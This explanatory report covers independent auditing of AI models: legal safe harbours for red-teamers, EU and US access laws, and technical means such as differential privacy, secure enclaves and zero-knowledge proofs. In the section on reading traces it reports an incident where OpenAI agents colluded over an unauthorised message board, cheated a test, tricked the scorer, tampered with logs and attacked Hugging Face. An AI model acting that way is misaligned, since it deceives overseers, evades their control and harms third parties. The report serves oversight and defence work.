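Most researchers have no agreement with an AI company. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for them. Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who red-team in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. The company could let an independent body, such as a university, decide who qualifies, or explain each suspension and offer an appeal.

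The two methods suit different audits. If a university vouches for the loan auditor in advance, the auditor can avoid a ban for sending 7,700 similar prompts, but the company may learn which account to treat carefully. An appeal comes after a ban, so a journalist can test the ordinary product without revealing the purpose unless the company closes the account. The journalist may still lose weeks of work while the appeal is pending.

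*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) extends the proposal to cover what happens after someone finds a fault. Researchers would file standardised reports, and companies would accept reports about all kinds of faults and protect those who submit them. A central body would pass each report to every developer the fault might affect, because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often defeats another's.

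Companies have adopted only parts of the 2024 proposal. Several already protected conventional security research, such as looking for ways to steal customers' data, but not tests for bias or dangerous answers. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft, though the scope remained unclear. The European code of practice described below contains a broader promise.

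An AI company's promise cannot bind everyone who might sue, and it cannot change the law. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions, and one already covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, campaigners asked for an exemption to protect people who test generative AI for bias and other harmful outputs. The Librarian refused on the advice of the Copyright Office, which found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms and account bans, not from this part of copyright law. The next exemptions are due in October 2027.

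The refusal was reasonable on that evidence. A copyright exemption would not have solved the main problem, because a company could still have closed an auditor's account.

### What the laws require

The table shows who gains access to test a model or examine a company's records under each measure.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who gains access |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force | The European Commission and experts it appoints |
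| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Independent evaluators whom the company selects |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Neither outsiders nor the state; the state receives reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Neither outsiders nor the state; the state receives reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Independent auditors |
| US FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposals | Government evaluators |

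The EU has the strongest power now in force. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Academics cannot use Article 92 on their own, but the Commission could appoint them as experts.

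The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives outsiders a more direct role. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators before releasing their most capable models, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone suitable. Evaluation teams should receive the access they need, which can include logits, reasoning traces and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

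After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, its reasoning and its least restricted version. They promise not to train on these evaluators' tests or retaliate against them for publishing, if the evaluators follow safety and disclosure rules. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These terms resemble the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but they protect only evaluators the company has accepted, not everyone who opens an account. They also cover only tests of released models, so they would not have removed Anthropic's veto over METR's review of an internal document.

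American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

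SB 53 also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but only if they report to certain recipients, such as the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone responsible inside the company. Outside evaluators are not among them, so the provision would probably not protect an employee who told METR something without permission. Toner points out that existing whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, which leaves many warnings about AI safety unprotected. She urged senators to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

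Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will reveal more if auditors test models themselves than if they mainly compare a company's records with its published framework. A comparison of records could have confirmed that Anthropic ran its monitoring system without revealing how often the system missed something.

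Three federal proposals would give the government more direct powers, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let officials block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet in advance. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, with the legal backing that METR lacks.

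Government access solves the problem of companies refusing to cooperate, but the public learns less if officials keep their findings secret. A government that buys AI for its armed forces may also not want to embarrass a supplier. Toner recommends different channels for different information. Tests involving weapons can go to the government, an auditor working at the company under a confidentiality agreement can check commercially sensitive material, and the public can receive the rest.

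### Could evaluators leak what they see?

Companies are right that evaluators can be a weak point. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. The stolen key worked only with public models, but a key to an unreleased model that showed its raw reasoning would have let the thieves collect training data until someone noticed.

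Even a modest evaluation could produce valuable data. If an evaluator ran 38 tasks 30 times each and kept the raw reasoning, it would have 1,140 traces, slightly more than the s1 team used to improve its model. Those traces would be less useful than s1's because they would cover 38 problems instead of 1,000. But a test for rare outputs across many prompts could produce a much larger and more varied set.

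The known thefts did not come through auditors. Toner lists a hacker who entered OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023, a Google employee convicted of taking confidential files, and a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies. That record is only mildly reassuring, because few auditors have had deep access. Toner also notes that spies can already try to steal the companies' secrets, so the relevant question is how much an evaluator adds to that risk.

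Confidentiality agreements deter deliberate leaks but cannot undo them. A frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, while the evaluator METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months and intends to spend them on research. If METR leaked an Anthropic model, Anthropic could win a lawsuit and still recover only a fraction of its loss. Personal liability under trade secret law may deter individual evaluators more effectively, but it could also make them too cautious about what they publish.

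It is therefore safer to limit what evaluators can take away than to rely on compensation afterwards. Evaluators who work in a company's offices on its equipment, as METR's team does, have little reason to copy thousands of traces onto their own systems. Secure enclaves can offer similar protection remotely. Neither arrangement stops evaluators from remembering a training method, which Toner says may take only a sentence to describe. Companies could ask evaluators to wait before joining a rival, which would protect such secrets without letting companies veto what evaluators publish about risk.

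## Technical ways to give access without giving away training data

An auditor often needs only a number, which a company could release without the records behind it. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model's hidden reasoning contains a plan to mislead the user, and the developer has 10,000 stored traces. Sending the traces would hand over ten times as many as the s1 team used to improve its model. Instead, a program could read them on hardware that the auditor cannot copy from and return only the count, such as 120 of 10,000.

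That is a rate of 1.2%. The standard error is √(0.012 × 0.988 ÷ 10,000), or 0.11 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 0.2 points. A rival who stole the result would get one number instead of the 25 million tokens of reasoning in the 10,000 traces, at 2,500 tokens each.

The table sets out five ways to give auditors this kind of access.

| Arrangement | Auditor submits | Runs on | Comes out | Could still leak | Auditor must trust |
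|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research account | Prompts | The company's usual servers | Answers, perhaps with log probabilities | Everything the account receives | That the account reaches the model customers use |
| Company runs the auditor's code | A program | The company's servers | Approved results | Details pieced together from many results | That the company used real and complete data |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted prompts or a program | Hardware neither side can look inside | Whatever both sides approved | Secrets exposed by a flaw in the enclave | The chip maker, the cloud company and the software |
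| Reading room | Questions | Computers in the company's office | Notes and a report | What readers remember | That the company shows all the relevant records |
| Cryptographic proof | Test texts | The company's servers | A result and a proof | The result itself | The proof software |

### Hiding a single record with noise

Even a count can expose a single trace. Someone could ask how many of the 10,000 traces contain a certain phrase, then ask for the same count with trace 4,817 left out. The difference between the answers shows whether that trace contains the phrase, and enough such questions could reconstruct the whole trace.

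Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise, so that any result is almost as likely with a given record as without it. Formally, a procedure M satisfies the definition if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set of results R,

P(M(D) in R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in R)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. One record can change a count by at most 1, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell shape) with a scale of 1 ÷ ε is enough. When ε is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 and stays within 3 of zero 95% of the time. The auditor might receive 118 or 122 instead of 120, and the margin of error grows only from 0.213 to 0.215 points. When ε is 0.1, the margin of error grows to 0.35 points.

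The question about trace 4,817 no longer works, because the true difference is 0 or 1 and the noise in the difference is typically about 2. Someone who could repeat the question a thousand times could average the noise away. The values of ε therefore add up across questions, and the company has to limit the total. Burnat and Davidson propose setting such a limit for each researcher who uses platform data, with ε between 1 and 10. They acknowledge that the method does not suit studies of individual moderation decisions and that noise can hide effects in small groups. If four of the 120 traces were in Welsh, for example, noise of up to 3 would make the Welsh count almost useless.

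Mistakes by the program that reads the traces matter much more than the noise. If it catches 80% of the deceptive traces and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, a count of 120 means only about 88 traces are deceptive. The auditor can make this correction only if someone has read a sample of traces to measure the program's error rates.

### How a secure enclave works

In an ordinary data centre, whoever controls the computer can read what it processes. A secure enclave is a protected environment whose memory the chip encrypts with a key that exists only inside the hardware. The chip maker also burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. Outsiders can check these signatures against the maker's published certificates.

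When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter of the original. The chip signs the list of hashes, and the auditor and the developer each compare it with the hashes of the software they agreed to run. This check is called remote attestation. If the hashes match, both sides send their encrypted material to the enclave. In the example of the 10,000 traces, the developer would supply the traces and the auditor would supply a counting program. Both would approve the code, and the enclave would release the count, shut down and erase everything.

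In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it described as the first test of this kind on a proprietary model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. Google loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, supplied unreleased prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech from the MLCommons AILuminate benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software coordinating the test.

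Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5% for the added computing overhead. The pilot is evidence that the procedure works, but it is not evidence that Gemini is safe, because they do not publish the model's scores.

The pilot also required more trust in Google than an ideal enclave would. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip maker are unlikely to conspire against a customer. But Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators also could not inspect all the code, because rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. An enclave on another company's cloud would remove some of these concerns.

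AVERI received the model's answers and judged them itself. An enclave with the same settings would give an evaluator all 10,000 reasoning traces, so protection against copying depends on the output rule that both sides approve.

Evaluators can also study a model's internals inside an enclave, but encryption slows this work more than it slows ordinary use. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) of Tinfoil describe a test that Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran on Tinfoil's hardware. The model was GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights and ran on eight Nvidia chips. Encryption made the work 33–38% slower when a tool recorded the model's activations, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use. The difference arises because the tool makes the processor send the graphics chips hundreds of separate instructions for each token, and every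 instruction crosses an encrypted connection. A slowdown of about a third is acceptable for an audit, and better software could probably reduce it.

### Flaws that attestation can miss

An enclave's security depends on the software and settings around it. WhatsApp uses enclaves to summarise messages with AI without letting its owner, Meta, read them. Before launch, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the system. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 flaws, eight of them severe.

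In one case, the system loaded a settings file after it had computed the hashes. A malicious employee could have used the file to start a program that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid. In another case, attestation reports did not show when the enclave had made them. An attacker who broke into an enclave once could have kept its report and impersonated the enclave indefinitely. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the flaws fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

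Trail of Bits considers these flaws to be implementation mistakes, which other enclave projects are likely to repeat, rather than faults in the basic idea. They still give AI companies a legitimate reason for caution, because a similar flaw in an audit enclave could expose a model's weights.

### Research accounts and less precise log probabilities

A company could avoid special hardware by giving approved researchers accounts that return more information than customer accounts do. The company would check the researcher's identity and project once, then exempt the account from the automatic bans that an audit can trigger.

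Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* reports that Google already limits the security version of Gemini 3.8 Flash to vetted defenders through its Fairwind Program. A similar programme for auditors would have to decide what extra access to include. Each addition carries a risk. Libon and colleagues found that a single extra feature, letting the user write the start of the model's answer, can change whether a defence against copying works.

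Some audits need deeper access to a model less than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the audited model, their number of queries and their size. More queries and larger auditing networks helped more than deeper access when measuring unfair differences between groups. Access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting a company that reports false answers to an auditor's queries. In tests for detecting lies by four open-weight language models, the main benefit came from the first hidden layer opened to the auditor. The fairness and false-answer tests used small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to a model like GPT-6. Still, a company that refuses to provide log probabilities for a discrimination audit could partly compensate by offering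 free queries.

A company could also round the log probabilities it returns. If it rounded them to the nearest 0.01, an auditor could still detect a token's probability rising from 60% to 61%, because the log probability changes by 0.0165. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 would hide the change, since both values would become −0.5.

Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would also increase the number of requests the auditor needs, from 23 to about 600 before the change and the same number after it. An attacker could average out the noise by repeating requests too. The company can prevent this by deriving the noise from the prompt, so that the same question always gets the same error. This would also help the auditor, because an identical error before and after the change cancels out.

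The noise would hardly affect the loan audit. At a refusal rate of about 10%, it shifts each probability by about one percentage point and raises the number of requests from 98 to 106.

Adding noise to the logits could blur the exact relationships between them that reveal a model's width. An attacker might still recover those relationships by using more prompts, so the company would have to test how much noise is enough. Noise would do little against distillation, because a student model that learns that a word has a probability of 11% instead of 10% has still learned almost everything useful.

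### Sending the program to the data

Platforms can let researchers analyse data without receiving it. The Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments, companies and civil society groups formed to tackle extremist content online, tested this in 2023. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes projects with Twitter, LinkedIn and the video platform Dailymotion.

LinkedIn opened about 70 million rows of data to remote queries, according to OpenDP, which supplied the differential privacy software. The data recorded what LinkedIn's recommendation algorithm had shown people. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that outside researchers completed audits of the recommendation systems at LinkedIn and Dailymotion this way.

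In OpenMined's system, a researcher first writes a program using mock data, which has the same columns as the real data but invented contents, and serves only to get the program working. The platform reviews the program and runs it on the real data, and the researcher receives the approved result. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* warns that synthetic data can miss the subtle social disparities auditors are looking for, and recommends combining remote analysis with controlled access to real records.

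Without an enclave, the researcher has to trust the platform to run the approved program on complete data. The platform also sees the program and could work out what the researcher suspects. An enclave can prove which program ran, but not that the platform supplied every relevant record.

### Why someone has to read the traces

A counting program finds only what its author told it to look for, so it could miss something like the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour.

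According to a summary of the findings by Greenblatt (2026), the contractor, about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, had been using an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

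A program that counted traces containing cheating might have returned a high number without showing that the agents were cooperating. Someone had to notice the message board before anyone could write a program to count the agents using it. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but Jackson and Ford count this among several missed chances to uncover the activity.

The investigators worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the visit covered seven questions agreed in advance, that the investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. In a passage reprinted by beSpacific (2026), METR stated that, apart from the cases it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

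Reading and counting work best together. If 1.2% of the 10,000 traces share a fault that nobody has defined, an auditor who reads 250 chosen at random has a 95% chance of seeing it. At ten minutes a trace, this takes about 42 hours, or roughly a week's work for one person. The auditor can read the traces on the company's computers and take away only notes. Once the auditor describes the fault, a program in an enclave can count it in all 10,000. To find a fault that occurs in only one of the 10,000 traces, the auditor would have to read nearly all of them or rely on another AI model to pick out unusual ones.

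### Proving which model the auditor tested

An accurate audit can still describe the wrong model. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that Anthropic also has a restricted version, Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Neither the European Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration the EU agency is testing.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way for customers to check that they are using the model that was audited. An enclave runs the auditor's test and publishes the result in a public log, together with hashes of the model and the test. The company later serves customers from an enclave too. Before sending a prompt, a customer's software checks that the hash of the model in that enclave matches the model hash in the log.

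The prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip without an enclave. Generating 10,000 traces of 2,500 tokens each would therefore cost $1,450 instead of $30, and on one machine it would take about 157 days instead of a day and a half. Enclaves on graphics chips, such as the one Google used, avoid most of this overhead.

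Even a harmless update to the model changes its hash, so the company needs either a new audit or a rule about which updates don't require one. A hash of the weights alone also doesn't cover the filters and standing instructions around the model, so the attestation has to include those too if the audit is to describe what customers receive.

A zero-knowledge proof can do some of this without special hardware. It is a mathematical proof that a computation gave a certain result, and it keeps some of the inputs secret. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use one to prove how well a secret model performs on an auditor's texts:

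1. The auditor specifies what to measure.
2. The developer publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts.
4. The developer runs the model on the texts and sends the result with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

The developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test, because the auditor chooses the texts only after the commitment. The measurement can be the total log probability of a text the auditor supplies, but most commercial APIs no longer return this value.

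Producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These times cover the main operations in the model, not a complete audit. If each of 10,000 texts needed its own 131-second proof, producing them one after another would take about 15 days, and the largest commercial models have far more than 13 billion weights.

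A proof about committed weights does not show that the company uses those weights to serve customers. To show that, the company would have to attach a proof to its answers, as *NanoZK* (2026) proposes. The company would still see every prompt, so an evaluator who wants to keep a test secret from the company needs an enclave. For now, enclaves also require much less computation. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes them as an efficient alternative to the prohibitive computation of zero-knowledge proofs.

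### Data donated by users

Researchers can also get records from the people who use a platform. EU data protection law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and large platforms and chatbots let users download it. In a typical data donation study, a volunteer opens the file with a program on their own computer. The program extracts the relevant entries, removes names and shows the volunteer what is left. The volunteer then decides whether to send it to the researchers.

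Donated data can expose gaps in a platform's official tools because the platform does not choose the sample. Donors' viewing histories, for example, revealed that videos were missing from TikTok's research API. But volunteers differ from other users, and they may delete embarrassing entries. There are also rarely enough of them to study uncommon events. If a scam reaches one user in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of 500 donors has seen it. Donated messages may also include the words of people who never agreed to take part.

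Donation also works for chatbots. The WildChat project, published in 2024, offered people free use of ChatGPT if they agreed to share their conversations, and collected about a million. Researchers can use the collection to study how people misuse chatbots, but developers of open models have also trained on it. To avoid supplying training data, a donation project has to keep the conversations in an enclave or reading room, as a company would.

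### Labels that allow research but refuse training

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on AI preferences in 2025 to give robots.txt the standard purpose labels it lacks. Under its early drafts, a site could write:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The first two lines let every crawler collect the pages, and the third refuses permission to train AI models on them. A university could study the pages, and the Internet Archive could save them. The site can also send the label with each page, so an archive can store it with its copy and later users will know about the restriction.

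The label cannot stop anyone from training on the page, but in the EU it can have legal force as a machine-readable opt-out from the copyright exception that commercial AI developers rely on. The separate exception for research organisations applies regardless of the label. Companies that signed the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice also promised to follow robots.txt. In the United States, a site owner depends more on contracts, lawsuits and blocking.

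Blocking works only if the server can identify the crawler, and crawlers can use false names. Another IETF group is developing a way for crawlers to sign their requests cryptographically. A site could then admit a university's crawler and refuse an impostor. The signature would show who operates the crawler, but not what happens to the pages afterwards. If the university passed them to an AI developer, the site would have to rely on a contract or the law.

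### Are the obstacles institutional?

Burnat and Davidson argue that the barriers to safe access are institutional, not technical. They point out that Apple, Google and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy, and that hundreds of research projects a year use the Census Bureau's 37 secure data centres. They estimate that an enclave for platform data would cost $2–5 million to set up and could restore 90–95% of the research that was possible before the restrictions.

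*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of data. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, but moving the data and computing the result took only 71 seconds of that. After the Gemini pilot two years later, the main bottleneck was still the human work of legal agreements and code review.

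But the Gemini team left some code uninspected because the engineering was too difficult. The largest models also need many connected chips instead of one. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* concludes that the enclave hardware is ready for use, but that developers still have to build and test the tools auditors would need to study a model's internals inside an enclave. Zero-knowledge proofs are further than enclaves from practical use on large models. Following a campaign across several platforms is also technically harder than studying a single platform, because each platform holds only part of the evidence.

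Burnat and Davidson's claim is therefore right for counts of stored records and for research on a single platform's data, but too strong for deep tests of the largest models. Common standards could shorten the negotiations, and NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations to inform voluntary standards. Reading rooms need no new technology. An agreement set the seven-question limit at OpenAI and gave the company the right to redact the report. A regulator with the power to inspect could have set different terms.
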